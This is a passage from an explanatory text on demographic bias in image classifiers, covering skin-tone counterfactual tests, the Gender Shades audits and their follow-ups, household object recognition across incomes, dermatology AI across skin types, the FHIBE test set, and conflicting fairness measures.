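Even for gender, the fit does not show that the pairings caused the bias. The gender labels for the data came from a classifier built on a vision-language model, which was trained on images and text from the web. Girrbach and colleagues noticed that the classifier sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. If both the classifier and CLIP tend to mark a half-hidden figure in scrubs as a woman, that shared tendency accounts for part of their agreement about "nurse". The human checks found no case in which the classifier confused a clearly visible man with a woman, so this probably explains only a little of the fit.

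A high $R^2$ also reflects the ranking and spacing of words, not the size of the effect on any picture. The measure $d(c)$ divides by the standard deviation, as in the earlier association test, so the fit could be just as good even if every word's link to gender were too weak to change a tag. To learn whether an app will mislabel women holding drills, someone has to test it on pictures of them.

The most direct test would be to remove some of the pairings from LAION-400M, retrain CLIP from scratch and see whether the matching associations shrink by the predicted amount. Girrbach and colleagues did not retrain any models. The balancing experiments by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues come closest to this test. They found that associations between gender and occupation weakened in proportion to the time a model spent on balanced data. Together with the planted skews in the transfer experiments,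 this result makes it likely that most of the fit between the data and the model's gender associations is causal. For race, Girrbach and colleagues propose starting with a rebalanced dataset, in which enough words would occur with people who are not white to measure the relationship.

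## Tests that change only a person's appearance

A gap between two groups' average results can come from anything that differs between their pictures. Suppose a classifier that sorts portraits by gender mislabels 25% of short-haired women and 5% of long-haired women, whatever their skin colour. If 80% of the dark-skinned women in a test have short hair, compared with 20% of the light-skinned women, an auditor would find error rates of 21% for dark-skinned women and 9% for light-skinned women, even though skin colour doesn't affect the classifier's results.

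A matched-picture test compares a model's output on two pictures that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature of the person. The photo pairs in the basketball study were an informal version, since they showed different people in similar scenes. A stricter test edits a single picture. Write $f(x_i)$ for the model's score on picture $i$ and $x_i'$ for the same picture with darker skin. The average effect of darkening is then

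$$\bar d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x_i')-f(x_i)\big].$$

In the example, this average would be zero, because each woman keeps her own hair.

### Recolouring real portraits

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM Research used this method to investigate why commercial gender classifiers made so many errors on dark-skinned women, a problem the *Gender Shades* audit had found. They ran 1,204 portraits of parliamentarians through IBM's own Watson service, which correctly classified 98.5% of light-skinned women and 82.5% of dark-skinned women.

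The team separated each picture into one brightness channel and two colour channels. In these evenly lit portraits, the colour channels were nearly the same for light and dark skin, so the team could alter apparent skin tone by changing brightness alone. Their first method added a fixed amount to the brightness values. Their second used optimal transport to find the smallest change that would give the skin a chosen distribution of brightness values. This method was slower, but its results looked more natural.

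Lightening the dark-skinned women's skin barely changed most scores. With the second method, 76.6% of the scores changed by no more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 (female) to 1 (male). Nine of the 212 women were correctly classified only after lightening, compared with five under the first method. Darkening the skin of 296 light-skinned women produced at most two new errors. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

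That understates the paper's result. At an accuracy of 82.5%, the service had misclassified about 37 women, and lightening corrected nine of them, roughly a quarter. If no label changed the other way, lightening closed about 4 of the 16 percentage points between dark- and light-skinned women. Brightness may therefore explain part of the gap, but something else must explain most of it.

Hair length could explain only part of the service's lower accuracy for dark-skinned women. The service was right for 75% of dark-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair. Short hair was also more common among the dark-skinned women (72%) than among the light-skinned women (46%). But the service was more accurate for light-skinned women at either length, at 90% for short hair and 99.5% for long hair. If the dark-skinned women had the same mix of hair lengths as the light-skinned women,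 the service's accuracy for them would rise by only about 4 points.

The team had no convincing way to edit hair, so they trained new classifiers on faces cropped to exclude it. The gap remained, with one version classifying 97.6% of light-skinned women correctly but only 82.5% of dark-skinned women. A classifier can evidently have the gap without seeing hair, but this doesn't mean Watson made no use of hair, because a network that lacks one cue has to use others.

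Muthukumar and colleagues looked for those other cues by searching for the smallest part of each face that would receive the same label as the whole face. This was mainly the lips, eyes and cheeks for women, and the nose and forehead for men. They suspect that differences in facial structure cause the unequal accuracy, and that celebrity training photographs taught the network to treat make-up as a sign of a woman. However, they ran this search on a separate, less accurate network and did not edit anyone's make-up or features to test the idea.

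### Generated faces

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) avoided the difficulty of editing hair by generating every face with a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic portrait. Annotators rated 5,000 generated faces for skin colour, hair length, age and other features, and the team used the ratings to work out how to adjust the numbers to change each feature.

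The directions overlapped at first, so that shortening the hair also made a face look more masculine. The team therefore adjusted each direction to be at right angles to the others. If $n_k$ is the original direction for feature $k$, the adjusted direction $v_j$ for feature $j$ satisfies

$$v_j^\top n_k=0 \quad\text{for every } k\neq j.$$

They generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, each set covering every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Because edits do not always work as intended, annotators rated the finished faces, giving five ratings per feature, and the team treated the annotators' judgment of gender as the correct answer. After discarding faces that looked fake or ambiguous, and those of children and teenagers, they had 5,335 pictures.

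The team trained two gender classifiers, one on CelebA and one on FairFace. On real portraits of parliamentarians, both made by far the most errors on dark-skinned women. On the generated faces, changing skin tone made no consistent difference. To separate the features, the team fitted a logistic regression,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j \beta_j x_j,$$

where $p$ is the probability of an error and $x_j$ is 1 if the face has feature $j$ and 0 otherwise. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age had significant effects, while the effect of skin colour was negligible.

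Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the parliamentary portraits, in which hair length varies with skin colour. A developer guided by the portraits would collect more pictures of dark-skinned women, whereas one guided by the generated faces would collect more pictures of children and of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races. On hair, the generated faces are better evidence than the cropped faces, because the same classifier made more errors on women when their hair was shorter.

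The result on skin colour is less certain. The generator tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, and the annotators had not recorded earrings. A classifier could use them to recognise her as a woman, which would hide an effect of skin colour. The generator had also learned from mostly light-skinned faces, so its dark-skinned women may not look much like real ones.

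A dataset with few dark-skinned women also has few examples of their hairstyles, facial features and make-up. A network could misclassify real women for that reason and still pass a test that only darkens skin, even if the edit were perfect. The two studies are evidence against skin colour being a major cue for gender, but they do not rule out errors caused by having too few dark-skinned women in the training data.

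### Classifiers that did respond to skin colour

A larger test did find a skin-tone effect. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) used a generator to lighten or darken the skin in 30,000 celebrity portraits. They then ran the portraits through three commercial gender classifiers and one trained on FairFace. The table gives the percentage of faces each classifier labelled correctly. "Unchanged" pictures passed through the generator without a change of skin colour.

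| Classifier | Women: darker | Women: unchanged | Women: lighter | Men: darker | Men: unchanged | Men: lighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 98.8 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 94.8 | 90.7 |
| Microsoft | 99.1 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 97.7 | 95.8 | 92.6 |
| Clarifai | 93.0 | 95.3 | 96.0 | 92.2 | 85.9 | 80.1 |
| FairFace | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 96.6 | 92.9 | 87.6 |

All four classifiers labelled more faces female when the skin was lighter. Darkening the skin raised Amazon's error rate for women from 0.3% to 1.2%, a fourfold increase, though errors were still rare. The main weakness is that Thong and colleagues kept the gender labels of the original photographs. If lightening also made a man's face look more feminine to people, some of the "errors" would match human judgement. Balakrishnan and colleagues had collected fresh ratings to deal with this problem.

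Lightness is only one part of skin colour. When Thong and colleagues made skin redder without changing its lightness, the accuracy of Microsoft's classifier on unsmiling faces fell from 80.8% to 69.8%. Lightening the skin reduced it only to 76.4%. The typology angle ignores the red-green axis, so it could miss much of an effect like this.

Gender classifiers have only two labels, but a photo app may use thousands. In *Gender Slopes*, Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) tested open-ended tagging services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. They collected web photographs of people in 129 occupations, changed the apparent race of one face in each by small steps, and pasted the altered facial skin back into the photograph. For each label, they measured its frequency at each step relative to its frequency at the midpoint, then fitted a straight line to the results.

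For each unit of change towards a Black appearance, IBM's service applied the label "President of the U.S." about 37% more often and "first lady" about 32% more often. Clarifai's applied "musician" and "singer" about 5 to 6% more often, while "physician" and "beautiful" became more common with change towards a white appearance. The only label of this kind listed for Google's service was "beauty", which became 6% more common in that same direction. The services were generally less sensitive to race than to gender.

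The "first lady" result resembles ImageNet's skew towards dark skin under the same label. IBM may have trained on similar photographs, but its training data is private. Joo and Kärkkäinen also found skewed image search results, such as 86% women for "nurse". They think skewed online pictures are the likely source of the services' biases, but they could not check this against any of the services' training data.

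### A thermometer labelled "gun"

In 2020, a comparison of two pictures became widely known outside research. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated systems, submitted a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer to Google's image-labelling service, which labelled it "gun". The service labelled a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device". The pictures differed in more than skin colour, so a second test used one photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. Adding a salmon-coloured overlay to the hand changed the label from "gun" to "monocular", according to Kayser-Bril's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*.

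Google apologised and stopped returning "gun" for the picture within days. It said its investigation had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones" and "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher on bias at Delft University of Technology, tried several images and thought the system might be inaccurate without being statistically biased. She said nobody could call it biased without more rigorous testing.

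This change of colour was enough to remove "gun" from the labels for this photograph, but that does not establish that the service links dark skin with guns in general. Both labels were wrong, and Kayser-Bril notes that most systems had been trained on very few images of such thermometers. When no label fits well, several wrong ones may have similar scores, and almost any edit could change which one the service returns. An overlay also alters the shading of the hand and its contrast with the object. Tinting the hand blue, or putting a dark overlay on a light-skinned hand, would have been a useful control.

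A tester looking for a pattern would need many thermometer pictures and would count how many gained or lost the label "gun" when the hand was lightened. If 10 pictures lost the label and 10 others gained it, the classifier would be unstable but would show no lean in either direction. If 18 lost it and 2 gained it, the direction would matter, because a classifier with no lean would produce a split at least that uneven, in that direction, about once in 5,000 tests. If only one picture changed, a classifier with no lean would have a one in two chance of removing the label.

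Google's reply does not settle the question either, because the company gave no error rates by skin tone. Firearm errors can occur at every skin tone and still be several times as common at one of them. Google adjusted its confidence scores, which would suppress wrong "gun" labels whatever their cause. Kayser-Bril suggests that dark-skinned people probably appeared more often in violent scenes in the training data, but he had no count of the data to support this. If he is right, the classifier learned to associate dark skin with violence.

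### Matched faces and vision-language models

Newer vision-language models can answer questions about a picture, so researchers can ask them directly about crime or status. Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, generated 50 scenes, each in four versions showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. Ten scenes could be read as showing a crime. For example, a person opening a window might be a burglar or the homeowner. The researchers asked four research models to choose between the two readings, and none gave significantly different answers for Black and white people.

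The models' longer descriptions varied more with the person's appearance. One model described a nonexistent gun in pictures of Black people holding a baseball bat or wearing a ski mask. Ten scenes are too few to rule out a moderate difference in the direct answers, and Fraser and Kiritchenko acknowledge that small unintended differences between the pictures could have affected the models' responses. But the gun error suggests that a test with only two permitted answers can miss an association between race and guns.

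Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, used 171,000 generated pictures and 57 million responses to address the problem of small samples. For each set of matched pictures, they subtracted the lowest toxicity score among the responses from the highest. The average difference was usually small, but some sets produced highly offensive text about one group and not the others. Random variation in wording makes the highest score exceed the lowest even when a model treats everyone alike, so a difference does not by itself show bias. Pictures of Black people accounted for 40 to 50% of the most toxic responses in the sets with the largest differences, which is more informative because random variation would not affect one group more than the others.

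Matching can also reveal group differences that variation in expression or lighting can obscure in ordinary photographs. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, measured how strongly CLIP associated faces with phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person". They used 18,000 generated faces from a collection for which *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) had gathered human ratings. CLIP's scores clearly separated the race and gender groups on these faces, but the groups overlapped on two collections of real photographs. Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age.

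Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches more directly in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*. They took 48 photographs of people at work and made ten versions of each, changing only the apparent race and gender of the face. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess each person's salary and education, then calculated how far the guesses for each group departed from the guesses for everyone, with zero meaning no difference.

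| Answers about Black people | Uncontrolled photographs | Face-only edits |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 19.4 | 3.9 |
| Education | 2.5 | 4.9 |

Most of the apparent racial difference in salary guesses disappeared when the scene stayed the same, but the difference in education guesses grew. An audit that uses ordinary photos can therefore overstate or understate the effect of race on a classifier's guesses.

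The form of the question also mattered. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro two versions of the same photograph and asked which person earned more, the models chose the same group almost every time in over 70% of the pairings between groups. A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a nearly constant one, much as a classifier exaggerates a skew by always choosing the most probable label. Forced-choice results therefore provide little evidence of how often a photo app with a sensible threshold would display a wrong tag.

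### What an edit changes besides the skin

Image editors have biases of their own, because they too learned from pictures. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, used three editors to show people in various jobs and circumstances, without requesting any change of skin colour. The editors lightened the skin in 62 to 71% of the pictures, more often for Black and Indian people (72 to 75%) than for white people (44%). These figures come from AI raters. Human raters saw a smaller average shift but also found that it differed by race. A researcher who used such an editor to change only a person's clothes could end up measuring the effect of lighter skin.

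Lighting is harder to separate from skin tone because a camera records only their combined effect. In a simple model, the brightness of a skin pixel is

$$b=r\times e,$$

where $r$ is the share of light that the skin reflects and $e$ is the amount of light falling on it. Skin that reflects 60% of the light at half strength has the same brightness as skin that reflects 30% at full strength. Editing a face to be darker therefore also resembles putting it in shadow, and a classifier may respond to either. A better test would vary skin tone and lighting separately and together, then check whether darkening the skin has the same effect in good light as in bad. The faces that Hausladen and colleagues used did vary in lighting, but Hausladen and colleagues found small differences in brightness between the race and gender groups that could still affect the comparison.

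### Sensitivity to skin tone and its cause

Suppose a well-made test shows that a photo app labels more thermometers "gun" when the skin of the people holding them is darkened. The app could have learned to associate dark skin with guns, or its training pictures could have included too few dark-skinned hands holding ordinary objects. Comparing matched pairs of images can't distinguish between these causes.

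Knowing which images a classifier was trained on helps explain its results only if someone has counted the relevant pictures. The FairFace classifier in the test by Thong and colleagues was trained on a dataset with balanced racial groups, yet it responded to skin tone about as strongly as the commercial systems did. The cause might be an association between light skin and women, but it could also be a shortage of dark-skinned faces, because the audit with SkinToneNet found very few of the darkest skin tones in FairFace.

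Researchers could run the matched test on two networks, one trained on half of a dataset and the other on all of it, as in the experiment from the theory section. If a shortage of training images causes the label changes, darkening the hand should change the second network's labels less often than the first's. If an association causes them, the effect should largely remain in the second network.

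## Measured error rates of commercial systems

A matched-picture test isolates one feature of a person, but in customers' photographs skin tone, hair, clothing and lighting all vary together. To measure the errors customers get, auditors send a commercial service pictures of people whose demographic group they know and count the wrong answers for each group. Companies keep their training sets private, so an audit can measure a gap between groups without finding its cause. The results also go out of date when a company replaces the model behind its service, which it can do at any time.

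### Portraits from six parliaments

The best-known audit grew out of an art installation in which Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student, used a commercial program to track viewers' heads. The program worked unreliably on her darker-skinned colleagues, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. Existing collections for testing such programs were of little help in measuring the problem. In IJB-A, a US government collection of 500 public figures, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were dark-skinned women.

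For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru built a test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries rank high for women's share of seats and their populations have skin tones towards opposite ends of the range. Three annotators recorded each person's gender and Fitzpatrick skin type, and a surgical dermatologist decided the final skin types. The study grouped types 1 to 3 as lighter and types 4 to 6 as darker, so an error of one type changes a person's group only when it confuses types 3 and 4.

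In April and May 2017, "Gender Shades" tested gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose service is called Face++, on the portraits. The table gives the percentage of each group that each service misclassified.

| Service | Dark-skinned women | Dark-skinned men | Light-skinned women | Light-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
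| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The paper describes these percentages as one minus the "positive predictive value", which would make them the share of "female" or "male" answers that were wrong. But its other figures add up only if the percentages are the share of each group that the service misclassified. IBM's service labelled about 94 of roughly 270 dark-skinned women as men. MIT Media Lab reports that two of the services misclassified almost 47% of women with the darkest skin type, close to the 50% error rate expected from random guessing.

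A company testing on an ordinary collection of images could easily have missed this. IBM's service had an overall error rate of 12.1% on the parliamentarians. If its error rate for each group had stayed the same, its overall error rate would have been about 5% on a collection with the demographic proportions of IJB-A.

The systems also misclassified dark-skinned women as men more often than they misclassified dark-skinned men as women. Face++ made the first error for a third of dark-skinned women and hardly ever made the second. Thong and colleagues later found a similar pattern when they darkened the skin in celebrity portraits. The cause could be a learned association between light skin and women, or a tendency to classify unfamiliar faces as male. IBM's service was less accurate on dark-skinned faces of both sexes, so a tendency to classify faces as male cannot fully explain its errors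 on them.

### Why the first audit could not identify the cause

The companies did not describe their training data in their documentation, so Buolamwini and Gebru could not compare the error rates with it. They did check one rival explanation, picture quality. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and varied less in pose, and a classifier might do worse on the African portraits for that reason alone.

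South Africa's parliament has both light- and dark-skinned members, and its portraits are consistent in pose and lighting. Among its 437 members, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the dark-skinned women and nobody else. Only about 27 of the members were light-skinned women, but if the true error rate for them had also been 23.8%, the chance of seeing no errors would have been about 1 in 1,500. Differences between the parliaments' photographs therefore cannot explain the whole gap.

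Several causes are still possible. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that dark skin may go together with face shapes and ways of presenting gender that were rarer in the training data. If so, the data would still lack suitable pictures, but a developer could not find the gap by checking skin colour alone.

Only IBM's service reported confidence scores. They were close to 1 for light-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for dark-skinned women. Lower confidence would be expected if the training images included few similar faces, but conflicting cues in a face, such as short hair and make-up, could also cause it.

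### What happened after the companies updated their services

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, and all three released new versions within about six months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the new versions in August 2018. They also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos, a smaller face-analysis company.

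| Service | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 | Dark-skinned women, 2017 | Dark-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |

Amazon's and Kairos's results in 2018 resembled those of the companies audited in 2017. This is evidence against the idea that every company's technology was improving at the same rate regardless of the audit. The comparison is imperfect because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017.

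Two of the companies explained what they had changed. Microsoft expanded and revised its training and test data, started collecting new pictures with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier itself. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson, told MIT Media Lab that the new model used half a million images "with balanced types" and a different neural network. He said the work had taken eight or nine months and was not specifically a response to the audit.

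The strongest conclusion is that nearly all the portraits contained enough information for a correct answer, since the error rate at Face++ fell from 34.5% to 4.1% on the same pictures. Noise, in the sense used in the theory section, can therefore account for at most a small part of the original error, although poor exposure of dark skin may have made the task harder.

The evidence that a scarcity of training images caused the errors is weaker. Microsoft and IBM both changed the data and the model together, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Microsoft's improvement can't have come only from making the classifier more likely to answer "female", because its error rate for dark-skinned men and women combined fell from 12.9% to under 1%. The new images are a plausible reason, but they could have helped either by reducing the scarcity or by weakening a learned association between,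 say, long hair and women. Microsoft lists hairstyle, jewellery and eyewear among the things that training data should cover.

IBM's service still misclassified about one dark-skinned woman in six after an update that used balanced data, so balancing the data may not be enough to prevent such errors. Muthukumar and colleagues, the IBM researchers who lightened the skin in these portraits, reported nearly the same error rate, so the gap they could only partly explain was probably in the updated version.

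IBM reported a much lower error rate for dark-skinned women, 3.46%, on its own copy of the test. Raji and Buolamwini traced the difference to a confidence threshold: IBM counted only the answers in which its service was at least 99% confident, whereas the auditors counted every answer. Dark-skinned women had the lowest confidence scores in the first audit, so this threshold probably excludes more of their pictures than any other group's, including many that the service misclassified. Excluding them might be reasonable if the product also withholds uncertain answers, but a developer who uses the service without the threshold will get the higher error rate.

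### New faces and other tasks

A company could also have tuned its classifier to portraits of parliamentarians. The auditors had not released their test set, but anybody could assemble a close copy from the parliaments' websites. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) provide a partial check in *Saving Face*. They collected 20 pictures of each of 80 celebrities, divided equally among the four groups, and ran them through three services in October 2019.

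| Service | Largest gap between groups, gender | Largest gap between groups, age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | 0.5 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

The near-equal results on gender suggest that Microsoft's improvement was not confined to parliamentary portraits. By then Amazon had also released a new version. Clarifai, which no earlier audit had tested, still had a gap like those of 2017. Celebrities are easy test subjects, though, because training sets contain many photos of them, so a service may do better on celebrities than on its customers' relatives.

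Microsoft's and Amazon's age classifiers were least accurate on dark-skinned women. Raji and colleagues infer that an audit may prompt companies to fix only the task it covers. This is plausible, and it matters for photo apps, because fairness in gender classification is little evidence of fairness in an app's thousands of other labels. The age figures are rough because each group had only 20 people, so one actor who looks young for their age could shift a group's result by 5 percentage points. Nobody had measured the same gap before the updates, so it may have been wider then.

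None of these error rates describes a current product. IBM ended its face-analysis service in 2020, and Amazon's and Microsoft's classifiers made almost no errors on unedited portraits of women when Thong and colleagues later tested them.

### Household objects in rich and poor homes

It is hard to tell from a face audit whether errors come from a shortage of training pictures or from the visual effects of skin colour. Pictures of soap, beds and stoves avoid that difficulty. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) used Dollar Street, the household photo collection also used in the fine-tuning experiments. Their version covered 264 homes in 54 countries and recorded each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices.

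"Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?" (2019) tested the commercial services of Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and one network trained on public data, on 20,455 pictures of 117 types of object. Human annotators judged whether any of a system's top five labels matched the object. Accuracy was about 10% lower for pictures from homes with a monthly income below $50 than for those from homes with more than $3,500, and all six systems showed the same pattern. Average accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher for pictures from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso.

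In one example, all six systems labelled soap in a Nepalese home as food, including bread, sweets and turmeric. If the errors had come from chance differences between training runs, six separately built systems would probably have disagreed. They more likely learned from similar pictures, in which soap is usually in a bottle. This is the statistical bias described in the theory section, and a shortage of examples can cause it.

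DeVries and colleagues mapped ImageNet, COCO and Open Images using location data from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and found that all three had too few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. They also point to English search words as a factor, since searching Flickr for "wedding" or "spices" in Hindi returns visibly different pictures. The maps cover public collections rather than the companies' own data, so they are indirect evidence about the commercial services.

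Income and country usually go together, so the team repeated the analysis on 2,221 pictures from India alone and found that accuracy still rose with income. A company that collected more pictures from India but took them all in prosperous homes would therefore miss part of the problem.

Spurious correlations, as well as scarcity, probably cause errors here too. DeVries and colleagues give the example of toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom. If nearly every toothbrush in the training set is beside a sink, a network can use the sink as evidence of a toothbrush and fail when there is no sink. A network can similarly learn to associate a label with a group of people.

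Some of the recorded errors may also come from the test rather than the classifiers. Dollar Street labels some objects by their use, so a picture labelled "refrigerator" may show a clay pot that keeps food cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) cites a straw mat labelled "bed" and adds a separate label for the visible object. A classifier that outputs "mat" is correct, but the original test could count that as a mistake. Such labels are more common for poor homes, so they exaggerate the gap. The annotators also all lived in the United States and may have misjudged some unfamiliar objects, although DeVries and colleagues think this had very little effect.

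Despite these reservations, the audit shows that commercial classifiers can serve some users worse than others even when no face is in the picture. The Dollar Street experiment by Wang and Russakovsky is also consistent with a shortage of suitable training pictures, since adding a few more during fine-tuning raised a network's score considerably.

### Skin-condition classifiers

A skin-checking tool has to judge the skin itself, so a shortage of dark-skinned patients could do more harm there than in a photo app. Developers have often tested on too few of these patients to measure the harm. *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021) examined the data behind Liu and colleagues' system for diagnosing skin diseases. Fewer than 3% of its validation cases had Fitzpatrick skin type 5, and just one had type 6, so the measured accuracy for type 6 could only be 0% or 100%.

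Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues assembled Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 images that includes many more people with the lightest and darkest skin than usual. Biopsies confirmed every diagnosis. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), an early version of a study published in 2022, reports that existing algorithms did worse on DDI than on their developers' own test sets. Both dark skin and uncommon diseases contributed to the drop. One of the algorithms, DeepDerm, was trained on images from the same clinics as DDI, which makes differences between clinics a less likely explanation.

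Most developers do not share their algorithms, so researchers could test only a few. Much of the evidence therefore concerns research models, and downloadable apps may be more or less accurate.

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, found that the AUC was 0.07 lower for darker skin, which means about 7 more wrongly ranked pairs of lesions in every 100. It attributes the difference to unbalanced training data, but pooled test results cannot establish that because the studies also varied in diseases and cameras. Performance was highest in specialist clinics and lowest with smartphones, which is discouraging for consumer apps whatever the user's skin tone.

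A different imbalance offers better support for the role of training data. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, a review of the field, describes an algorithm that was trained mainly on images of East Asian patients and performed poorly on white Americans. If the only problem were that dark skin is harder to diagnose, the algorithm should not have performed poorly on light-skinned patients. The result is consistent with accuracy depending on which patients are in the training data, though the two groups probably also had different diseases.

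The contrast between a lesion and the skin around it also affects accuracy. Most lesions are dark, so they stand out less on dark skin. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) sorted pictures by this contrast and found a significant effect of skin tone when contrast was low but almost none when it was high. Fine-tuning on the same collection reduced the effects of both skin tone and contrast, so at least part of the problem was that the network had not learned to use the information in low-contrast pictures. Adding pictures of dark skin to the training set should help most if they include lesions that are hard to see.

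Error rates also vary with the type of disease, which complicates all of these comparisons. Rikhye and colleagues, cited by Kunwor and colleagues, found that the errors of a privately owned system for remote diagnosis depended more on the type of skin condition than on who the patient was. Kunwor and colleagues' own models showed no consistent disadvantage for dark skin. When they gave a model pretrained on dermatology pictures only ten labelled examples from each of seven broad disease categories, its balanced accuracy reached 0.41. A developer with a small budget may therefore gain more by adding pictures of the conditions its users have, provided that those pictures also cover the users' range of skin tones.

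### Vision-language models and the FHIBE test set

Newer tools can describe a rash in words and answer questions about it. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) tested SkinGPT-4, a vision-language model for skin conditions, across all six Fitzpatrick types. Between the lightest and darkest skin, diagnostic accuracy differed by 0.10, and ratings of how useful the answer would be to a patient differed by 0.15. Accuracy alone could therefore understate the difference a consumer would notice.

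Two other medical models, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, did worst on the darkest skin type in a test of the ten most common diseases in a public collection. They scored 28.1% and 9.8% on that group, according to *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025). Random guessing would score about 10% if the models had only those ten diseases to choose from. These scores show poor accuracy for dark-skinned patients, but not how much better the models did on other patients, since a model could do almost as badly on everyone. The comparison also comes from a paper that presents a competing model.

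The main recent advance in testing on everyday photographs is a new set of test pictures. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, November 2025) introduced FHIBE, a Sony AI collection of 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people in 81 countries and territories. Participants submitted pictures of themselves, agreed to their use for testing AI and were paid, and they can withdraw their pictures later. They stated their own ancestry and pronouns, so auditors do not have to guess a person's race or gender from a face. The pictures come from 785 camera models and show many poses and settings, which makes them closer to a phone's photo library than official portraits are. About 45% of the pictures (44.7%) come from Africa, compared with about 3% of those in COCO.

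Xiang and colleagues tested models on eight tasks, including face detection and outlining people in a picture, and asked general-purpose models questions about the images. They confirmed several known biases and found that performance was lower for older people. The general-purpose models also strongly associated people's pronouns and ancestry with stereotypes. None of the eight tasks is photo tagging, so these results do not give the error rate of a photo app.

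FHIBE is also too small for reliable comparisons between some of the groups its labels define. When Xiang and colleagues divide it by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together, the result is 1,234 groups with a median of nine pictures each. If a classifier makes no mistakes on nine pictures, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 28%. The uncertainty is greater if several of the nine show the same person. Broader groups, such as everyone with a given skin tone, give more reliable figures.

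Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?* says users may not train models on FHIBE's images, except for tools that reduce bias. This matters because a test becomes less informative once developers have trained on its images. It also means that a company can use FHIBE to find a shortage in its training set but needs other images to fill it.

### When fairness measures disagree

Even with good test images, auditors have to decide what counts as equal treatment. Suppose an update cuts a classifier's error rate from 20% to 6% for dark-skinned people and from 5% to 1% for light-skinned people. The difference shrinks from 15 percentage points to 5, but the error rate for dark-skinned people rises from four times the rate for light-skinned people to six times. A company could correctly report that the difference fell, and a critic could correctly report that the ratio rose.

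A deeper conflict arises when a condition is more common in one group. Let $\pi$ be the share of a group's pictures that show cancer, $s$ the share of those cancers that the app flags, and $f$ its false positive rate. The share of the app's warnings that are correct is then

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+f(1-\pi)} .$$

The table applies this to a hypothetical app that flags 80% of cancers and has a false positive rate of 10% for everyone.

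| | Light-skinned users | Dark-skinned users |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that show cancer | 10% | 2% |
| Cancers flagged | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| All pictures flagged | 17% | 11% |
| Warnings that are correct | 47% | 14% |

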